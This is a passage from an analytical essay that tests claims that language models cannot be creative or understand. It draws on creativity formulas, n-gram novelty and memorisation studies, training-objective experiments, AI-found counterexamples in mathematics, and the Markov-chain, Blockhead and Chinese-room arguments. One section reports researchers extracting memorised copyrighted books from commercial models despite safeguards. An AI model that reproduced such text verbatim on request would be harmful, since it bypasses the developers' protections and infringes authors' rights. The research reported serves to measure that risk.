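The algebra is correct for single words, but the conclusion is about whole works. A work can be new even if most of its words were easy to predict from the words before them. The "Sam" table can produce "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", which isn't in its corpus. In that table, every word after "do" has a probability of 1, so the formula gives each a creativity of zero. The sentence is new because it joins the start of one training sentence to the rest of another.

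Applying the formula to a whole work doesn't help. A 1,000-word story in which every word had a probability of one half has a probability of about 10^-301. If that number is also the story's effectiveness, its creativity is practically zero, and so is the creativity of every other long text, good or bad. If readers judge its effectiveness instead, the story can be both novel and effective, and the algebra no longer limits its score.

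The ceiling would also apply to people, because a language model can give a probability to each word of a published novel, and each word would score at most 0.25. Dolan's claim that human creators can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness requires measuring the two separately, which the argument doesn't do for language models.

Probability is also a poor measure of how effective an ending is. "Red wrench", another of Dolan's examples of a nonsensical ending, would make sense in a story where the cat has just knocked over a toolbox. A model that used that context would give the ending a higher probability, and a reader might still enjoy the surprise.

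Even the figure of 0.25 depends on the scale. Taking the square root of the product would raise the maximum to 0.5 without changing the model. Dolan notes that treating novelty as $1-p$ simplifies ideas from information theory. If we measure novelty as surprise in bits, $-\log_2 p$, the highest-scoring word has a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.5, and the score no longer runs from 0 to 1.

The University of South Australia (2025) announced the result with a caption describing ChatGPT as "limited by its architecture", and quoted Cropley as saying that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture. But the formula contains nothing about attention, layers or embeddings. It gives the same ceiling for a bigram table and for any new architecture that assigns a probability to each next word. Dolan also mentions studies that placed AI-generated stories and solutions at about the 40th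 to 50th percentile of human work. These studies are more direct evidence about the models they tested, but they can't establish what later models will be unable to do.

### Relativity from old physics

Misra, a professor at Columbia University, bases his limit on a thought experiment about a language model with unlimited computing power, trained on physics from before 1915. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) predicts that the model could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results creatively, but would never derive Einstein's relativity, because that requires a new conceptual structure.

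The training cutoff is too late for Misra's example of the new structure, which is rejecting absolute time and proposing spacetime. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski proposed spacetime in 1908, so both ideas would be in the training text. A fair test would either train only on text from before 1905 or ask the model for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915.

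Misra's research on Bayesian inference suggests a more precise version of the claim. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis $h$ and updates it when data $D$ come in:

$P(h \mid D) = \dfrac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$

If a theory $h$ starts with probability $P(h) = 0$, Bayesian updating keeps it at zero whatever the data. A model that only did Bayesian inference over the theories in its training text could therefore never arrive at a theory that was not among them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers come very close to exact Bayesian inference on artificial problems, even on sequences much longer than those in training.

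But the argument works only if the new theory starts with a probability of exactly zero. The softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, including a correct paper on relativity. A training text also doesn't define a single distribution that a model must stay within, because there are many ways to extend it to sequences it doesn't contain. A count table and Saul and Pereira's class model, for example, extend the same text differently. So the question is whether the new theory would be probable enough for the model to reach it in a feasible search. The experiments show that small transformers can do Bayesian inference, but they don't establish an upper limit on what larger ones can do.

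In *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, Misra (2026) gives another reason for the limit. The digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code can generate them from the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the digits look, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Deep learning minimises a penalty derived from Shannon entropy, and Misra concludes that it "learns the outputs" but not the program.

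The penalty doesn't favour learning outputs over learning programs. A network that had learned only that all ten digits are equally common would incur a penalty of 3.3 bits per digit, while one that computed pi would incur none. The program is hard to find because a network that computes pi almost correctly may predict the digits no better than guessing, so training by small adjustments has nothing to build on. Misra may be right about many cases for this reason, but the limit would then come from the training method, whereas Misra called for "a different kind of architecture" on a podcast transcribed by StationLM.

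The experimental evidence is mixed. The transformer trained on the paths of planets did not arrive at Newton's law, as Misra would expect. But small networks can replace memorised answers with a general rule, as happens in grokking.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Misra's by dividing inference into three kinds. Induction finds rules in many examples, deduction derives consequences from premises, and abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain the observations. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's axioms, but argues that it has no mechanism for proposing the axioms themselves. Einstein had too little data for induction, and deduction can't produce its own premises. That is a reason to think the discovery required abduction, but not a reason to think a language model is incapable of it. Language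 models routinely propose explanations, and the hard part is proposing a good one. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a model of the physical world that learns from more than text, which would change the training data as well as the architecture.

Someone could run a version of Misra's experiment by training a model only on old text. A success would refute the prediction, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Physicists before 1905 wrote far less than current models need for training, and almost everyone who read their work also failed to discover relativity. As Misra recounts, when an 1887 experiment failed to detect the aether, the medium thought to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the aether and proposed that objects contract as they move through it.

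Proofs found by machines wouldn't refute Misra either, if a proof counts as exploring existing axioms. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* lists a February 2026 essay by Misra called "AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter."

### Counting new phrases

Measurements of novelty do not rely on these thought experiments, but they measure something simpler. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, calculated the share of a text's n-token sequences that never occur in a model's training corpus. They had Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and searched the model's entire training corpus of 334 billion tokens for every sequence.

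Merrill and colleagues also needed human writing for comparison. The text that Pythia's developers had held back from training was unsuitable, because 13.6 percent of its documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training corpus. The researchers instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected.

| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
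|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model produced slightly more new short phrases than people did, but it also reused more long phrases. Many of these were software licences and standard code, which programmers copy too.

A second measure shows how much these results depend on sampling. At each token, Merrill and colleagues found the longest run ending there that also occurs in the training corpus, and then averaged the lengths:

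| Text | Average length of match |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, temperature 0.5 | 14.2 tokens |
| Pythia-12B, temperature 0.95 | 6.6 tokens |
| Pythia-12B, temperature 1 | 6.2 tokens |
| Pythia-12B, temperature 1.1 | 4.3 tokens |
| Human writing | 4.7 tokens |

The same trained network can therefore overlap with its training text either more or less than human writing does. Size also has an effect. At temperature 1, the average match was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 6.2 for the largest. Both are transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how much a model copies.

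These averages can hide long copies. If a program copied one document in a hundred in full and wrote the rest afresh, about 99 percent of its 100-token sequences would still be new. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such copies in 14 open models, using 200 books from a collection that several of the models are known to have trained on. At small intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. Even this low threshold requires the model to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87 percent on average.

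Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book when prompted with the first few words.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models can do this too, despite their developers' safeguards against it. The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorised. Across eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered 10 percent or less.

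Exact matching misses some copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a case where, under the sampling rules, a model had no chance of continuing a passage exactly but an 86 percent chance of producing a version within five small edits of the original.

A memorised book is the closest thing in a language model to an entry in a lookup table. Llama 3.1 70B stores a few books almost whole and reproduces little of most others, so the architecture allows memorisation but doesn't determine which texts a model memorises. Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons for the difference between books are not fully understood. Memorising one book doesn't prevent a model from writing something new.

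### New wording and creative wording

N-gram novelty covers only half of the usual definition of creativity, because a new phrase can still be bad. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual phrases. Half of the main set of 100 passages came from *New Yorker* fiction. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of those stories. A phrase counted as creative if a writer judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original.

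Across the study's 8,618 ratings, writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if it was rarer in the models' training text. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds of that judgment. But even in the most novel quarter, writers did not judge the phrase creative in about 91 percent of ratings. This is partly because they found phrases original in only about 7 percent of ratings overall.

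Some creative phrases used very ordinary words. One writer praised "knowing that he wouldn't" for its blunt honesty and its insight into a character. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is much rarer, but a writer judged that it didn't fit its context. A count of new phrases would wrongly rank the second phrase above the first.

In the human writing, unusual phrases fitted their context as often as ordinary ones, but in OLMo-2's writing, each standard deviation of extra novelty reduced the odds of a good fit by about 38 percent. The effect was weaker in the older, smaller OLMo. So a higher temperature might raise a model's n-gram novelty above the human level without making its writing more creative.

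In a smaller test, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages, which four of the writers judged. Both models had about half the human authors' odds of producing a creative phrase. With so few passages, the true odds ratio could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9. The standard was also high, since the *New Yorker* publishes only a tiny selection of professional fiction. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones and no evidence of a permanent limit.

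### Changing the training objective

Nagarajan and colleagues designed small tasks in which a program can check novelty and correctness exactly. In one of the combinational tasks, the training data consist of triples such as "spies, shoes, sneakers", with arbitrary symbols in place of words. The third item is linked to the other two, like the answer to the riddle. The model must produce new triples that follow the same links. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

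The natural way to invent such a triple is to choose "sneakers" first and then pick two words linked to it. But the model has to write "sneakers" last, so it must choose the word before it starts writing. Ordinary training does little to teach the model to do this, because when it learns to predict the third word, it already has the correct first two and only needs to find what they have in common.

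The model then has to learn which second words can follow each first word. Suppose there are 10 possible answers, each linked to 50 words. A model that chose the answer first would need to learn 500 links, but one that learned word pairs directly would need to learn about 25,000 pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expect next-token training to need much more data rather than fail completely. That expectation is compatible with the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some of its rhymes in advance.

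To test the explanation, the researchers trained the same transformer, Gemma 2B, with an additional objective of predicting all the tokens of an example at once. The model wasn't given the correct earlier tokens, so it couldn't use the shortcut. Its score rose nearly fivefold on both combinational tasks, the second of which required sets of three items that were all linked to one another. With ordinary training, the model failed mainly by repeating its training examples.

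Both versions had the same architecture and produced their output one token at a time, so neither the architecture nor token-by-token output can explain the difference. This is direct evidence that the training objective can limit originality, and it counts against the common assumption that writing one token at a time is the problem. However, the benefit was small or absent in a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters, and only slight in larger GPT-2 models summarising news articles.

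The exploratory tasks required new arrangements under fixed rules. In one, the model had to list the links of a ring in scrambled order. For example, "3–1, 2–3, 1–2" is valid because the links form a single loop. The additional objective improved Gemma's score here too.

Nagarajan and colleagues also introduced randomness at the input instead of relying on random draws at the output. They began each training example with a meaningless random string, and gave the trained model new random strings to start from. The model then produced varied and original answers even when the program always chose the most probable token. With Gemma, this worked better than temperature sampling, which produced almost no original answers without the random strings.

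They speculate that a random string lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping many possible ideas open at each token. Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for Cropley's argument. The argument implies that always choosing the most probable word should produce the least novelty, but here it produced new and correct answers.

The tasks are far simpler than writing a story, and none of them involves transformational creativity. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model could write "sneakers" in its notes and then compose the riddle, so it wouldn't need a hidden plan for this task. The researchers doubt this would be efficient when there are too many possible ideas to write down.

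### Similar ideas from many users

A single response can be good while the responses as a group are too much alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Their stories got higher ratings for creativity but also resembled one another more. Axios' *Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which people thought up a toy that used a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94 percent "shared overlapping concepts".

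These two results are compatible. Suppose a model gives each user the same excellent idea half the time. Each user may be better off than without it, but at least a quarter of all pairs of users will have identical ideas. If each user had instead picked independently from 100 equally likely ideas of lower quality, only 1 percent of pairs would match. Tests that compare one model's answers with those of many people also favour the people on diversity, since a single novelist who answered the same question a thousand times would probably repeat ideas too.

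However, different models also produce similar ideas. Neuroscience News reports a study in which a single response often beat the average person on creativity tests, but Gemini, GPT and Llama models all tended to repeat the same ideas. Raising the temperature increased variety but soon produced gibberish. The report suggests that the problem is inherent in language models. The University of Essex's *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025) described no improvement over the previous two years in an earlier comparison, from May 2025, but the models compared are now old.

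Similarity across models doesn't show what causes it. As *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains, a model's output depends on its training data, on any later tuning with human feedback, and on how the program samples from its predictions. Commercial models are alike in all these respects as well as in architecture. If people who rate responses prefer the same safe ideas, tuning could make several companies' models converge on them. Comparing each model before and after tuning would test this.

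Later training seemed to make the wording of Clark and colleagues' Olmo models more unusual, though, so it doesn't make everything more ordinary. A model could express common ideas in uncommon words, and a measure based on n-grams would count its text as novel.

None of these comparisons with people changed the architecture while keeping the training the same. Michaelov and colleagues did this and found little difference in word probabilities between architectures, but their models were small, and models with similar word probabilities may still produce different ideas. If the pattern holds for larger models, replacing the transformer without changing the training would do little to make their ideas more varied.

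## What new mathematics found by AI systems shows

Novelty is easier to test in mathematics than in stories or product ideas, because specialists can check whether a proof is correct and usually know whether anyone had found it before. In 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians have published detailed explanations of two solutions, the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July.

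### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. That allows 16 steps of this length from a point, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each step one unit long. Larger grids allow more steps of equal length, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

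OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by proving that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, called number fields, of increasing dimension. Their points form a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates, and some steps in this lattice have length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point puts all the points in a plane, where those steps still have length 1. A suitable piece of the lattice has n points, where n is at most $c^f$, and each point has on average at least $u^f$ others at distance 1, where c and u are fixed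 numbers above 1. The average is therefore at least $n^{\log u/\log c}$, a fixed power of n. Number theorists already knew that number fields with the required properties exist.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a shorter version of the proof, which they checked themselves. They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the exposition. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose one, with no special training in mathematics and no program to guide it through proof strategies. People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems but did not suggest the method.

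Most of the model's written reasoning was a search for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, says the reasoning moves quickly through ideas from many fields and becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial one. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of this reasoning, not the original output. Even the original might not match the computation inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers, for example, did not match its internal computation.

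### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone in a small region around it. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

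Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find this counterexample:

$F(x,y,z) = \big((1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$
$\quad y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$
$\quad 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the counterexample with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

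In a 2026 post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the map works. Suppose a map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) has three possible linear factors, so three different pairs give the same product. But if we start from one pair and change the cubic slightly, its roots move only a little, and we can still tell which one came from the linear factor. The map can therefore be undone locally but not globally. The remaining step is to restrict the map to a set that three free coordinates can describe, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why this is possible.

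Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map. The determinant could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, while three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. Something must have narrowed the search enormously, but public information doesn't show how much of that was Claude's work. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem. As of late July, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, neither Alpöge's prompts nor the model's output was public.

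### The invariant subspace problem

When we rotate ordinary space around an axis, the axis stays where it is. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself. The whole space and the single point zero don't count. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace in the more general Banach spaces, but the question for Hilbert spaces remained open.

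In December an internal Claude model constructed an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the operator combines many small shifting blocks, and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof and ran it through three separate checkers. These checks are excellent evidence that the result is correct, but they don't show how the model found the construction.

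### How new the ideas were

The nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof admired it but disagreed about how original it was. Shankar concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Both judgments are hard to reconcile with Cropley's conclusion that language models can't exceed amateur-level creativity.

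Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample and that its construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians' combined expertise would have been enough to find it if they had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent studying the proof. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. A column from the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked.

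The approach was less obvious than "known approaches" suggests. As Sawin explains, the natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one number field and take larger and larger numbers from it. This gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and increased the number of dimensions. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of increasing the dimensions but found the idea intimidating because it is hard to keep track of how everything grows.

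Gowers proposes measuring this kind of difficulty by how long a hint an expert needs to reconstruct a proof, and how much time the expert then takes. If the hint is k bits long and the reconstruction takes t units of time, the difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of 2k + t, with an adjustment for hints that are short but surprising. For the unit distance proof, he suggests three hints, which are to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that an expert would need much more help to find Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which brought unexpected new tools into the subject. On this account, originality is a matter of degree and the AI proof is moderately original, though Gowers doesn't expect AI to stay at that level.

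Another test of an idea is whether other people can use it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another Erdős problem. The Jacobian map was harder to learn from at first. Fortune (2026) quoted Mathew's complaint that current models give the "how" of a result without the "why", though Tao's post soon explained much of the "why".

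Another example comes from more than a hundred solutions that OpenAI released in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two very different problems, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". This is close to Boden's combinational creativity.

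### What the results rule out

Nobody had found a disproof of the unit distance conjecture or this counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before, so no corpus contained them. The models can't have retrieved these answers whole, so the claim that language models only repeat their training text is false. The models could still have retrieved many parts of the answers. Wood notes that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related work, although the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

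Even the "Sam" table can write a new sentence, so novelty alone doesn't distinguish these models from a table of word counts. But the proofs are also correct, and a proof's later steps have to fit definitions and choices made pages earlier. A smoothed count table gives every text some probability, so it would eventually write the same proof by chance, but only after an astronomical number of failures. Infini-gram had trillions of tokens to search and still sometimes produced irrelevant words in ordinary prose. It is very hard to see how such a table could have written these proofs.

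All of these systems are still Markov chains, as long as the state includes the contents of any files and tools they use. Some Markov chains have therefore discovered new mathematics, so the argument that a language model can't discover anything because it is a Markov chain has a false premise. The discoveries are also not evidence that the models are something other than Markov chains.

### Where the credit belongs

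The transformer architecture alone does not explain these results, since an untrained transformer has the same architecture and cannot prove new theorems. Compared with early language models, today's systems have also had training that rewards correct answers, and they can write long chains of reasoning before answering. Some can run programs or make many attempts at a problem. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result gives no details of the model's architecture.

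The same network can look far more capable when it is given more attempts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise a success, which is much easier with a Jacobian counterexample than with a good novel. The "one shot" in the unit distance case means that one run produced the proof, but the model may have failed in other runs and on other problems.

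Henry Wilton complained in *Proofs and Prompts* that OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose the problems for its October release or how often its attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to record failures as well as successes in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open conjectures, with the same tools and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. These scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because the conjectures were among the hardest and most interesting of Erdős's open problems and the systems had to write their proofs in a formal language. A difference of about two problems is also too small to rank the systems reliably. But the test gives a success rate, which can't be calculated from a list of successes alone.

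People also contributed in ways that are easy to overlook. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member challenged an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The model failed, but by combining two existing lines of human work it raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. A proof of the whole hypothesis followed in November. Anthropic says the model was at first sceptical of its August finding and reached the final result after "some encouraging prompts". The staff member did not need to supply any mathematics to affect the outcome.

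To separate these contributions, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could test the same network on the same problems with and without reward training, or train a transformer and a model without attention the same way and allow both the same number of attempts. Nagarajan and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on small invented tasks, changing Gemma's training objective while keeping its architecture. None of the accounts of these mathematical discoveries includes such a comparison.

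## Arguments from architecture to understanding

Specialists can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody has an agreed test for understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent said yes and 49 percent said no. The dispute has continued, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason like humans.

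Without a test, people often argue from how the models are built. The sceptics' argument, written out in full, is short:

1. Language models are Markov chains.
2. No Markov chain understands anything.
3. Therefore, language models don't understand anything.

### Two meanings of "Markov chain"

The conclusion follows only if "Markov chain" means the same thing in both premises, but people tend to use a broad meaning in the first and a narrow one in the second.

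| Meaning of "Markov chain" | Language models are Markov chains | No Markov chain understands |
|---|---|---|
| A process whose next state depends only on its present state | True, with a fixed window | Needs a defence |
| A table of word counts | False | Plausible |

The theorem about fixed context windows establishes the first premise in the broad sense of "Markov chain". But the second premise then covers every computer with a finite memory, whatever program it runs, so anyone who accepts it needs a reason to think that no such computer could understand. It may cover people too. In most physical theories, the present state of the world determines what happens next, or at least the probabilities. If that is right, a person together with their surroundings has the Markov property, though perhaps not a finite number of states. Most people would reject the second premise rather than conclude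 that nobody understands anything.

The second premise is plausible in the narrow sense. The "Sam" table contains the word "ham", but nothing in it connects ham with pigs or breakfast. The first premise, however, conflicts with much of the evidence from trained networks. For example, Othello-GPT changed its moves when researchers edited its internal record of the board.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) discusses another test, which Patel and Pavlick ran on a GPT model in 2022. They gave the model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. They then reassigned the names so that every pair was new but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another, and the model scored 36 percent. When they assigned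 the names at random, it scored 13 percent. Memorised pairs would have been no more useful for the first reassignment than for the random one. The scores are low, but the gap between the two reassignments suggests that the model was using the relations among the colours.

A sceptic could reply that the model is a looser kind of table that retrieves the entry most similar to the input. Yetman's example is an English–French translator that compares words by their pairs of letters. It has stored "kitten" but not "kitty", and still translates "kitty" as *chaton*. Yetman answers that the features such a system uses to group its inputs are representations. The sceptic's reply also weakens the second premise of the sceptic's argument. It seems obvious that a list of word counts understands nothing, but much less obvious that a system understands nothing if it groups situations by their relevant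 features.

Another defence of the second premise appeals to memory. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes the writer Cal Newport, who objects that ChatGPT has "no persistent state" and no memory of past conversations. But people with severe amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories, can still understand what someone says to them. And an agent that saves notes keeps information between conversations. If memory is what matters, the argument should be about memory, and it will apply to some language models and not others.

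### From attention and layers to understanding

The defenders' argument has the same form. They say that language models have attention, many layers and learned embeddings, that anything with these parts does more than word statistics, and that language models therefore do more than word statistics.

An untrained network is already a counterexample, but a defender may find it too easy. A trained network is a stronger counterexample. Suppose we train a hundred-layer transformer on text that a program generated from the "Sam" table. Only the present word in that text carries any information about the next, so the network gets the lowest possible penalty by copying the table's probabilities. Some weights do this almost exactly. If the attention and feed-forward blocks add nothing, only the direct path from embedding to scores is left, and it can match the table's rows closely, though not perfectly,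 because the softmax can't output the table's zeros. The resulting network is a bigram model even though it has everything on the defender's list.

Defenders can make a weaker claim, that the architecture makes understanding possible if training goes well, and the example doesn't refute it. But the argument then depends on what training has produced, which a description of the architecture doesn't include. Millière and Buckner make this point about both sides. They argue that a model's architecture, training objective, size and data are often not enough to settle what it can do, so researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.

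Architecture can still rule out some computations. If a transformer of a certain size provably can't perform one, no amount of training will change that. To conclude from this that the transformer doesn't understand, someone would also have to show that understanding requires that computation.

### Blockhead and the size of its table

Psychologism is the view that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its inner workings. The standard argument for it uses Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that only retrieves prewritten replies. Millière and Buckner compare the machine to a student who finds the answer key to a test online and whose answers, though all correct, are no evidence of intelligence.

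Psychologism is the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it. This poses a difficulty for arguments from the Markov property, because Blockhead, which looks up its replies, and a machine that works them out can be the same Markov chain.

Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), replies to Block that the size of the machine matters. Blockhead needs an entry for every possible conversation, and the number of these multiplies with every word. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point, the questioner's first hundred words could take 10^100 forms, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. So any machine that fits in a building and converses well at length must use a far more compact method than Blockhead's. Philosophers who say only that a table is "possible in principle" ignore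 the difference between resources that grow exponentially with the length of a conversation and resources that grow much more slowly.

Aaronson's reply can be applied to language models without looking inside them. Their weights fit on a few computers, and they give sensible answers to long prompts that nobody has written before, so they can't be tables that store a good answer to every possible prompt. The argument depends on the answers being sensible, because a smoothed bigram table fits on a phone and also responds to every possible input, but its responses are nonsense.

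Unusual questions are better tests of understanding than common ones. Real conversations are much less varied than possible ones, so a system trained on trillions of tokens of text could answer many common questions from memory. Even a system that answers unusual questions by a compact method isn't necessarily intelligent. A pocket calculator multiplies without a stored table of products, and few people would say it understands numbers.

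### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies to all programs, compact or not. Searle imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out the characters listed there and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person does not know what they mean. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form.

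The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person following the rules is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His opponents reply that a second system in the same head could understand Chinese even if the person sincerely denied understanding it.

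Our intuitions about the Chinese room may also depend on picturing a small book and a few slips of paper. To produce a single token, Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication for each of its weights. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 13,000 years. Searle could fairly say that speed makes no difference to meaning, but few of us have reliable intuitions about a process on that scale.

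If the Chinese room argument succeeds, it supports the sceptics' second premise but makes the comparison with a Markov chain irrelevant. Its conclusion would apply to language models because they are programs, and would apply equally to a program with unlimited memory. The defenders' appeal to attention would also be irrelevant, since attention is another set of rules for manipulating symbols. Searle assumes the room's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at any task, and a model's success, even in proving theorems, doesn't refute it.

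### "Just" a next-token predictor

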